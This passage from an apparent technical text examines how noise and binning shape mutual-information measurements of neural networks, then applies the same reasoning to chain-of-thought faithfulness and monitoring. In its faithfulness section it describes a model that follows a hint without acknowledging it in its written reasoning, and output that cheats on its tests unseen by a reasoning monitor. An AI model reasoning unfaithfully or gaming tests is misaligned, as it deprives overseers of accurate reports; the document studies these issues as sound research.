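Researchers ran into this problem in a long dispute about how networks learn. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) measured each layer T's mutual information with the input, I(X; T), and with the correct label during training. They plotted one against the other on a graph called the information plane, where each layer traces a path as the network learns.

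Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks with up to seven layers on 12-bit inputs with a yes-or-no label. The units used tanh, a function that is almost linear near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. To calculate information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into. They then counted how many of the 4,096 possible inputs fell into each combination of bins.

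Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that the layers gained information about the label in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase. They attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small batches of examples. They believed the compression was largely why the networks avoided overfitting, that is, learning the training examples in a way that doesn't carry over to new ones.

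The difficulty is that a deterministic layer usually has no information to lose. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that if the units use a strictly increasing function such as tanh, the true value of I(X; T) can't change during training. There are two cases:

- If the input is continuous, I(X; T) is infinite. For example, if A is standard normal and we observe it with noise of size s, we receive ½ log₂(1 + 1/s²) bits. This is 6.6 bits for s = 0.01, and every tenfold reduction in the noise adds another 3.3 bits, without limit.
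- If the input is discrete, I(X; T) equals the entropy of the input for all weights except a set of volume zero. As with the unit z, different inputs almost always give different activations. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, every layer has exactly 12 bits, before and after training.

ReLU layers can lose some information because they turn all negative sums into zero. But in the tanh networks from the 2017 experiments, the compression must have come from the bins.

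Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby recognized part of this problem. In a section on "the crucial role of noise", they point out that, for a deterministic rule, mutual information can't distinguish a simple function from an essentially random one. They proposed adding a little noise to the rule, for example by treating the output of a sigmoid unit, which lies between 0 and 1, as a probability. But the hidden layers of their networks had no such noise.

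### What changing the bins and the activation function did

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, extended a 2018 conference paper that challenged all three parts of the theory: the two phases, the link between compression and success on new examples, and the role of randomness in training.

They first reproduced the compression with tanh. When they replaced tanh with ReLU and used 100 bins up to the largest activation, the compression disappeared from the ReLU layers. They found the same difference on images of handwritten digits and with two other ways of estimating information.

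Suppose a single unit has activation tanh(wX), where X is standard normal, and we sort the activation into 30 bins. If w is close to zero, nearly all activations fall into the middle bins, so the bin reveals little about X. As w grows, the activations spread out, and the information about X rises towards its maximum of log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. If w grows much further, almost all activations end up in the two outermost bins, so the bin reveals only the sign of X, which is 1 bit. Weights usually grow during training, so the measured information rises and then falls. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading over more bins.

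Saxe and colleagues then changed only the bins, making them narrower near −1 and 1 so that each covered an equal range of the sum inside the unit. The same tanh network no longer showed compression in most layers. With bins as fine as the computer's precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits.

They also trained the networks on all the examples at once, which removes the random choice of batches. The tanh networks still compressed. Some networks that compressed did poorly on new examples, and some did well without compressing. In one experiment with 30 relevant and 70 irrelevant inputs, the information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. It fell while the network was learning the relevant inputs, and the total information kept rising.

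According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a reply during the review of the conference paper. They accused the critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and gave an example of a ReLU network that did compress. The critics tried other estimators and still found no compression. A better estimator couldn't settle the dispute, because the true mutual information was constant or infinite. The two sides were measuring quantities that depended on how they had made the information finite.

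### Bins act like noise that the network never has

Saxe and colleagues compare binning to adding noise after the network has computed an activation, because both hide small differences between inputs. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which defends a form of compression, also treats binning as a way to add noise.

Rounding affects the copied unit much as noise does. Suppose that A, C and Y are equal, and we round A and Y to two decimal places but C to one. Each value of C then leaves about ten almost equally likely values of A, so A and Y share log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits given C. This matches the result for noise of size 0.1 on C and 0.01 on Y. If we round all three to the same number of places, A and Y share 0 bits given C.

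The exact input determines every unit's bin, so binning, unlike adding noise, leaves nothing random once we condition on that input. Binning can make a conditional independence claim nontrivial when the claim conditions on an activation, but not when it conditions on the whole input.

Saxe and colleagues describe another problem in an appendix. Noise that an analyst adds only to the recordings doesn't travel through the network, so the noisy recordings need not have the conditional independences that the network's graph implies. For example, suppose two successive layers each pass on a standard normal input X unchanged, and an analyst adds separate noise of size 0.01 to the recordings of both. The calculation is the same as for the copied unit, with X in place of A and the two recordings in place of C and Y. X and the second recording share half a bit given the first recording, as if information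 had bypassed the first layer, although the second layer receives only the first layer's output. If the second layer had received the noisy value of the first, the half bit would disappear.

The result also depends on the scale of an activation, even when the scale doesn't affect the output. Suppose one network has a hidden unit that computes h = X and a next unit that multiplies h by 1, while a second network computes h = 10X and multiplies it by 0.1. Both networks give the same output for every input, so they do equally well on new examples. But if we add noise of size 1 to the recording of h, the first network appears to keep 0.5 bits about X and the second 3.3. Saxe and colleagues used such a pair of networks to argue that once we add noise, we can't compare architectures by their mutual information.

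### Networks trained with noise

Goldfeld and colleagues avoided these problems by building the noise into the network. Every hidden unit adds its own Gaussian noise and passes the noisy value to the next layer. The layers therefore form a genuine chain, and I(X; T) is finite and can change. The researchers added no noise to the output layer, and they trained the networks with the noise switched on so the weights could adapt to it.

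To check whether these networks resemble ordinary ones, the researchers trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, adding different amounts of noise to the units. The ordinary network averaged 50 errors on the validation images. The networks with noise made 50 errors at a noise size of 0.05, 51 at 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. The activations of the networks with little noise also remained similar to those of the ordinary network.

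They found that compression occurred when the activations of different inputs moved close together. In their simplest example, one tanh unit receives −3, −1, 1 or 3 and has to separate 3 from the other three. Training increases the weight w, and the unit learns to compute approximately tanh(w(x − 2.3)). If the four inputs are equally likely and the noise has size 0.01, the information develops as follows:

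| w | Output for −3 | Output for −1 | Output for 1 | Output for 3 | Bits about the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.990 | −0.929 | −0.572 | 0.336 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −1.000 | −0.997 | −0.862 | 0.604 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −0.999 | 0.970 | 0.8 |

At w = 0.5, the outputs are far enough apart to identify all four inputs. Then the outputs for −3 and −1 merge, and later the output for 1 joins them. After that, the output shows only whether the input was 3, which is 0.8 bits of information.

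With noise of size 0.5, the same unit never compresses. The noise hides the differences among the first three inputs from the start, so the information rises as the output for the input 3 moves away from the others. It goes from below 0.55 bits at w = 0.5 to above 0.66 bits at w = 3. The noise level therefore determines whether training adds or removes information between these two weights. Goldfeld and colleagues found the same effect in the larger network from the 2017 experiments, where the activations still clustered under heavy noise but the compression was very mild.

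With noise of size 0.005, that network did compress, and the information in each layer fell as the activations formed clusters. When the researchers added a penalty that limited the weights, the clusters and the compression largely disappeared. The network with the penalty was 98% accurate on new examples, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. The difference is small, but it counts against the idea that good performance requires compression.

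They then returned to networks without noise and found that the entropy of the binned activations also tracks clustering. If many inputs have similar activations, those activations fall into the same few bins. The 2017 experiments had therefore measured a real change in the distances between activations, not in the information the layers contained.

In wide layers, binning can fail to show even that activations cluster. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per unit in the digit classifier trained with dropout. Almost every image still produced its own combination of bins, in every layer and throughout training, so the entropy stayed close to its maximum even though the distances between activations showed clustering. With two bins per unit, a layer of 128 units has 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, so coarse bins for each unit can still give a very detailed description of the layer.

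### Networks that really use coarse values

Another way to avoid an arbitrary choice of bins is to train a network that computes with coarse values. Lorenzen and colleagues rounded each activation to one of 256 levels (8 bits) during training and passed the rounded value to the next layer. For the data from the 2017 experiments, they could calculate I(X; T) exactly by running all 4,096 inputs.

Both sides were partly right. The output layer compressed in every experiment. The last hidden layer also compressed with tanh, so the original result was not merely an artefact of binning. No hidden layer compressed with ReLU on these data. Lorenzen and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with a layer of only two units on handwritten digits, and saw small compression phases. But that network reached only about 90% accuracy, while wider networks exceeded 95% and kept the maximum possible information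 in nearly all their layers throughout training. The researchers acknowledged that they had hoped to resolve the controversy but had not.

Their comparison of bin counts supports the criticism of the earlier method. With 30 bins, the ReLU network appeared to violate the data processing inequality, although the layers themselves cannot violate it.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 networks with hidden units that output only 0 or 1. They also studied how many examples are needed to estimate the information. A layer of D binary units has 2ᴰ possible states. If 2ᴰ is much larger than the number of examples, nearly every example has its own state, and the estimate stays near the logarithm of the number of examples. With 10,000 images, they consider estimates reliable only for layers of up to about ten units.

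By this standard, many earlier estimates are unreliable. Nothnagel and Geiger include the 8-bit networks in their criticism, because eight units with 256 levels each have about 10¹⁹ possible states. The objection is fair for results that apply to images in general, but it matters less for the 12-bit data, since the 4,096 inputs are the whole population rather than a sample.

Within the reliable range, most of the binary networks compressed, with information usually falling at least 25% from its highest value. In one network for handwritten digits, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which suggests it had mostly settled on one pattern for each digit. But compression did not reliably accompany better performance. Nothnagel and Geiger calculated 19 correlations between a layer's information and the network's accuracy, across different tasks, architectures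 and layers. In 12 cases, networks that kept more information were significantly more accurate, in 4 they were significantly less accurate, and in 3 there was no significant relationship. One reason may be that a layer can lose irrelevant details or lose what it needs for the task, and both count as compression.

Coarse values make I(X; T) finite, but these networks are still deterministic, so claims that condition on the input remain empty.

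### Dropout as a source of noise

Many networks already train with noise. Ordinary dropout, for example, gives each unit a fixed chance of being set to zero on each training step. If dropout turns off each hidden unit in the running example 20% of the time, A and S share 0.72 bits of information for the input 110, because S is 1 when A is on and 0 when it is off. With dropout, then, claims that units are independent given the input are no longer trivially true.

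However, ordinary dropout leaves I(X; T) infinite if the input is continuous, unless it cuts the layer off from the input entirely. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) proved this in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* by comparing the layer's information about the input with and without knowledge of which units are off. In a network with N units, this knowledge adds at most N bits. There is a positive probability that all units are on, in which case the layer's information about the input is infinite, and subtracting at most N bits leaves it infinite.

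Dropout with continuous noise can solve this problem. In Gaussian dropout, each activation is multiplied by a random number with mean 1. Adilova and colleagues proved that the information is then finite under mild conditions, and developed a way to estimate it. They trained several image classifiers with Gaussian dropout, including one that reached 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Their estimates showed compression in each case, but estimates from binned activations of the same networks did not. The paper leaves open two explanations for the difference. The bins may have been unreliable with so few examples, or the compression may not have depended on distances between activations, whereas with additive noise it did.

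Multiplying by noise also avoids the problem of scale. If we make an activation ten times larger, its noise also becomes ten times larger, so the information doesn't change. But a unit at zero receives no noise. For the input 000, the running example would still give A = B = S = 0 every time, and all claims about that input would again be empty. This matters for ReLU networks, in which many units are usually zero.

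### Where the dispute stands

Recent accounts no longer treat compression as a general law of training. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes compression as dependent on the activation function and the estimator, and explains that binned estimates in deterministic networks can track clustering. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reviews mixed results, including a 2018 study that found no compression with ReLU and a 2023 study that found both phases in VGG16, a much larger image classifier.

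The original claim of two distinct phases still appears in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which includes a 2018 version of the paper by Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby. The evidence since then supports the weaker claim that some networks compress under some definitions of information. A link between compression and performance on new examples has less support, because the binary networks showed no consistent relationship even though they avoided the main measurement problems.

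### When added noise is defensible

The clearest case is a network that runs with the noise, because the noise is then part of the system and its size is a fact about the network. A claim about a network that only trains with noise is also well defined, but it describes the network during training. Developers normally switch dropout off when they use the trained model. The input then fixes the value of every unit, so any claim of independence conditional on the input is trivially true again.

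Some researchers use a noisy network as a stand-in for a deterministic one. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) defends this for small noise, of around 0.01 in a tanh network, because the two kinds of network perform similarly and learn closely related representations. That similarity is reasonable evidence for claims about clustering, which we can check in the deterministic network by measuring distances, but much weaker evidence for claims about conditional independence. In the example of the copied unit, C is not an input to Y, so raising the noise on C from s = 0.001 to s = 0.1 has no effect on the network's output or performance. But it raises the information that A and Y share given C from 0.007 bits to 3.3 bits.

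If the network neither trains nor runs with noise, the analyst should at least show that the answer holds for a wide range of noise sizes. The analyst has to vary the noise on different units separately, because scaling all the sizes together keeps their ratios fixed, and that alone would make the answer for the copied unit look stable.

Some claims pass this test and still reveal something about the weights. Earlier, we added the units R = ReLU(X3 − X2) and E = X1 + R to the running example. E and B are independent given X2, although the wiring diagram doesn't show it. If we add private noise to the outputs of R, E and B, they remain independent given X2 for every combination of noise sizes, because R contains only noise when X2 = 1 and B contains only noise when X2 = 0.

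E and B are no longer independent if we add the noise inside the ReLU of R instead. Suppose that X2 = 1. If X3 = 1, the sum inside R is exactly 0, so the noise makes R positive half the time. If X3 = 0, the sum is −1, and small noise almost never makes R positive. R therefore carries some information about X3 to E, and B also depends on X3, so the two are dependent. To apply a result to the original network, an analyst therefore has to vary where the noise enters as well as how large it is.

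## Chance that a running model really has: sampled tokens, numerical variation and random weights

Conclusions about a network can depend on the noise analysts choose to add to it. A language model already involves some chance, because it normally samples each token from a probability distribution. The servers that run it also introduce small numerical differences, and its weights started as random numbers before training. The sources of chance we count determine which independence claims are nontrivial.

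### Sampled tokens

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, with P(token k) proportional to e^(score of k). A sampler draws one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The text so far determines all the activations and the scores. The draw is private noise that enters only at the new token, so given the scores, the token is independent of the prompt and of all earlier activations.

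Suppose the network in the running example writes a token K, where token 0 has score 0 and token 1 has score S. The probability of token 1 is 0.5 if S = 0, 0.73 if S = 1 and 0.88 if S = 2. In the next step, the network takes K in place of X2 and computes new activations A′ and B′. For the prompt 101, S is 0, so K is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and A′ and B′ both equal K.

| Quantities | Condition | Shared bits |
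|---|---|---|
| A and B | Prompt 101 | 0 |
| A′ and B′ | Prompt 101 | 1 |
| A′ and B′ | Prompt 101 and K | 0 |
| K and A | S | 0 |

In the first and third rows, independence is automatic because the condition fixes both activations. In the second row, independence could hold or fail, because the prompt alone doesn't fix what happens after the first sampled token. In the last row, K still varies when S is known, but K and A are independent given S whatever the weights are, so this independence comes from the sampler rather than from anything the network has learned.

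### Holding the noise fixed

In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) represent the randomness in sampling as explicit noise terms. They add an independent random number to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total. The numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, for which P(G ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x)). If token m has total x, another token with score φ has a lower total with probability exp(−e^(φ − x)). Multiplying these probabilities over all other tokens and averaging over x gives exactly the softmax probability of m.

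The prompt and the noise are now the inputs of a deterministic structural causal model. Together they determine the entire text and every activation, so every independence claim conditioned on both is trivially true again. But analysts can change the prompt or the network while keeping the noise the same.

For example, changing the prompt from 101 to 111 raises S from 0 to 2. If we sample separately for each prompt, the two tokens differ half the time. They would also differ half the time if we ran 101 twice, so a difference between two runs is no evidence that the prompt mattered. If both runs use the same noise, the tokens differ 38% of the time, and the change is always from token 0 to token 1.

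We can also ask what the model would have written if the prompt had been different. Suppose it wrote token 0 for the prompt 101, which means the noise must have favoured token 0. Among the noise values that fit this observation, 76% lead to token 1 for the prompt 111, compared with 88% among all noise values. Ravfogel and colleagues developed a method that draws such noise values for any observed text.

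They used it to test a method for editing facts in GPT2-XL. After an edit meant to make the model place the Louvre in Rome, they regenerated 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris, using noise inferred from the original sentences. Of the new sentences, 54.6% named Rome and 45.4% still named Paris. Other details often changed too. Edits of this kind also altered continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences, by about 10–15% in edit distance.

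Such results depend partly on the choice of Gumbel noise, because other mechanisms give the same token probabilities. A sampler could instead draw one number between 0 and 1 and divide that range among the tokens in a fixed order. Suppose tokens a, b and c each have probability 1/3, and an edit lowers a to 0 and raises b and c to 1/2. A draw of 0.6 gives b before the edit and c after it, even though the edit raised the probabilities of b and c equally. With Gumbel noise, a sampler that chose b before the edit would still choose b after it.

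Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice by showing that if a sampler adds independent noise from a single distribution to the scores and takes the highest total, the noise must be Gumbel when there are more than two tokens. They accept that other mechanisms are possible. The choice doesn't affect which activations are independent given the prompt, since that depends only on the token probabilities.

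### Written reasoning and hidden states

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. In every standard transformer, the answer is independent of the model's hidden states given the visible text, meaning the prompt and the reasoning. Because this independence holds whether or not the reasoning is faithful, it can't be used to show that the reasoning is faithful.

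Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, explain that only the tokens persist from one step to the next. The model caches some earlier results to save time, but it could recompute these and all its earlier hidden states exactly from the text. Even if the reasoning is gibberish, the visible text therefore fixes the hidden states at all positions before the answer, and only sampling noise can still vary the answer.

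Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference with programs that compute the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number is calculated from all the previous ones. One program writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Another adds 10 to each number it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtracts 10 before using a number or reporting the answer. A third skips some of the numbers and recomputes them when needed. For all three programs, the next number is independent of the earlier internal calculations given what the program has already written. But a reader who took the second program's numbers for Catalan numbers would be wrong, and none of the programs writes down the formula it uses.

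*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews evidence that hidden states can indicate whether an answer will be correct before the relevant reasoning appears in the text. This is compatible with the conditional independence because the hidden states contain no information beyond the text so far. They can put that information in a form that a simple probe can use, as A did for the XOR of X1 and X2.

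Some models reason without writing out their steps. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a design in which the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of sampling a token. These steps involve no chance, so the prompt determines them all, and the answer is automatically independent of them given the prompt. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead intervene on one step at a time and measure what changes.

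### Faithfulness claims that can fail

A claim about faithfulness can be false only if it conditions on only part of the visible text, or if an intervention breaks the usual link between the text and the hidden states. Several papers from 2026 leave the prompt out of the condition. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning faithful if the answer is independent of the instruction given the reasoning alone. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) calls this property completeness and writes it as I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where P is the prompt, C the reasoning and A the answer.

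Suppose a prompt asks a question with two options and includes a hint that is equally likely to name either one. The model always follows the hint, but it writes the same reasoning in both cases and doesn't mention the hint. Given the reasoning, the prompt and the answer share one bit of information, so the reasoning is incomplete. If the prompt is also given, the hidden states and the answer share 0 bits, as they always do.

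Completeness can also hold trivially. If the reasoning begins by copying out the whole prompt, it determines the prompt, and the condition holds whatever the model does next. The same happens in a sample where each reasoning text occurs with only one prompt. One way to avoid this is to pair the reasoning with a different prompt. Wang and colleagues keep the reasoning, replace the question and check whether the answer changes.

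Both papers also stop the answer tokens from attending to the prompt. This differs from conditioning on the written reasoning, because the model computed the hidden states of the reasoning tokens while attending to the prompt. In the example, the hint could still reach the answer through those states. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and count such information as passing through the reasoning. Their method combines the block with training on altered prompts and reasoning. It improved their overall faithfulness scores by an average of 37% over the best competing methods. These scores are evidence that answers respond more to the reasoning, but the block doesn't ensure that the written reasoning includes everything the answer depends on.

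Jia and colleagues checked their measures against the judgments of four language models. For questions on which a hint changed the model's answer, these judges assessed whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Measures based on entropy and on gradients ranked the two models in the same order. Jia and colleagues also measured how much the answer's probabilities changed when they blocked attention to the reasoning, and this measure ranked the models in the reverse order.

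*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information the reasoning and the output share given the prompt. If they share none, reading the reasoning can't help a monitor predict anything about the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. A positive value doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will help, because it might quote part of the output or justify an answer that the model would have given anyway. The measure also requires sampling. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the prompt fixes both the reasoning and the output, so they share 0 bits even if the output depends on every word of the reasoning.

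Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, apply a version of the Markov condition to the steps of a model's reasoning. For each step, they find a minimal set of earlier steps that, together with the prompt, is enough to derive it. They then measure how much information the step shares with the remaining earlier steps, given the prompt and that set. For example, if step 3 follows from step 2 alone, it should be independent of step 1 given the prompt and step 2. This independence can fail because the model samples each step, so step 1 can still vary when the prompt and step 2 are fixed.

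A model that ignored everything it had written would also have no unsupported dependence between steps. To distinguish such a model from one that follows its reasoning, Liu and colleagues need their second quantity, the information that steps share with their supporting steps. In their experiments, answers with more unsupported dependence were consistently more uncertain, but not consistently less accurate.

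None of these quantities shows by itself that the model uses its reasoning. Suppose a model always writes the correct intermediate result and then the correct answer. It may have used the result it wrote, or it may have worked out the answer again from the prompt. Both possibilities produce the same transcripts, as with the duplicated unit C. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes this distinction in synthetic tasks. Because consistent transcripts can come from either step-by-step reasoning or an explanation after the fact, the paper's stricter definition is based on whether the answer follows a change to the intermediate step. For Jia and colleagues, too, testing necessity (whether the answer depends causally on the reasoning) requires an intervention.

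### Varying answers at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the chance in sampling, because the sampler then always picks the highest-scoring token. The prompt should then determine the whole text, but on real servers it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a September 2025 experiment in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

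These differences begin with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In a language model, the order depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together and varies with how many other people are using it. Another common explanation is that the order depends on which part of the processor finishes first, but Thinking Machines found that a language model's forward pass normally contains no operations that work this way. When the researchers used operations that give the same result for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

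Units share this variation because the batch size affects arithmetic throughout the network. Suppose half of all requests to the running example arrive in large batches, and a large batch raises both A and B by 0.001. For a fixed input, A and B then have one bit of mutual information, although neither influences the other. They would have none if the noise in each unit were independent. The bit would remain if the change were a billion times smaller, but rounding both values to two decimal places would remove it.

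Batch size is therefore a common cause, like the topic that made X1 and X3 agree earlier. If we condition on the input and the batch size, A and B are independent again, but only because nothing is left to vary. (If the load changes while the model is writing, we have to condition on the batch size at every step.)

Numerical variation, unlike added noise, also can't separate a positive A from its duplicate, C = ReLU(A). Thinking Machines treats operations that work on one number at a time, such as ReLU, as unaffected by batch size. C would therefore copy every small change in A, and the output would still be independent of A given C.

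Once a rounding difference changes a token, its effects are no longer small, because every later step receives different text. In the Feynman experiment, activations after the 103rd token can differ between runs with the same prompt, for the same reason they can differ after a sampled token. If the runs also share all the tokens so far, only the rounding differences remain.

### Random weights

We can also keep the input fixed and treat the weights as random, as they are before training. Each unit in a layer has its own incoming weights, so if we draw every weight independently, the units are independent of each other given the previous layer's activations.

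All the units in a layer depend on the previous layer. Suppose that N hidden units are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that each unit in the next layer adds them up with independent random weights, equally likely to be 1/√N or −1/√N. Two units in the next layer are independent given the hidden units but dependent otherwise, because both tend to be further from zero when more hidden units are 1. The covariance of their squares is 1/(4N), which is 0.25 with one hidden unit and 0.0025 with 100.

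In the limit of infinitely wide layers, this dependence disappears. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) shows, one layer at a time, that the units of a layer become independent and identically distributed for a fixed input. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proves that the function a random deep network computes approaches a Gaussian process, whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The proof extends Radford Neal's 1996 work. *A brief note on understanding neural networks as Gaussian processes* (2021) lists independently drawn weights among the assumptions behind such results.

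*Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) explains that sampling the weights gives a distribution over functions. A trained network is a single function in which the previous layer fixes the value of every unit in the next, so the units are automatically independent given that layer. The independence in the theorems is informative only across many networks with randomly sampled weights. If we know the previous layer but not the weights that follow it, knowing the value of unit 7 does not help us predict the value of unit 8. We can't infer from this whether the two units do separate jobs, because neither has a job before training.

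Training can also make activations dependent across networks that started with independent random weights. Suppose that, for a certain input, two hidden units have activations equal to their incoming weights, a and b, and that the network's output is a + b. The weights start as independent random numbers, and gradient descent trains the output to be 1. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference stays the same while their sum approaches 1. A network that starts with a = 0.3 and b = −0.5 ends with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. Across all the fully trained networks, b equals 1 − a, so either activation determines the other.
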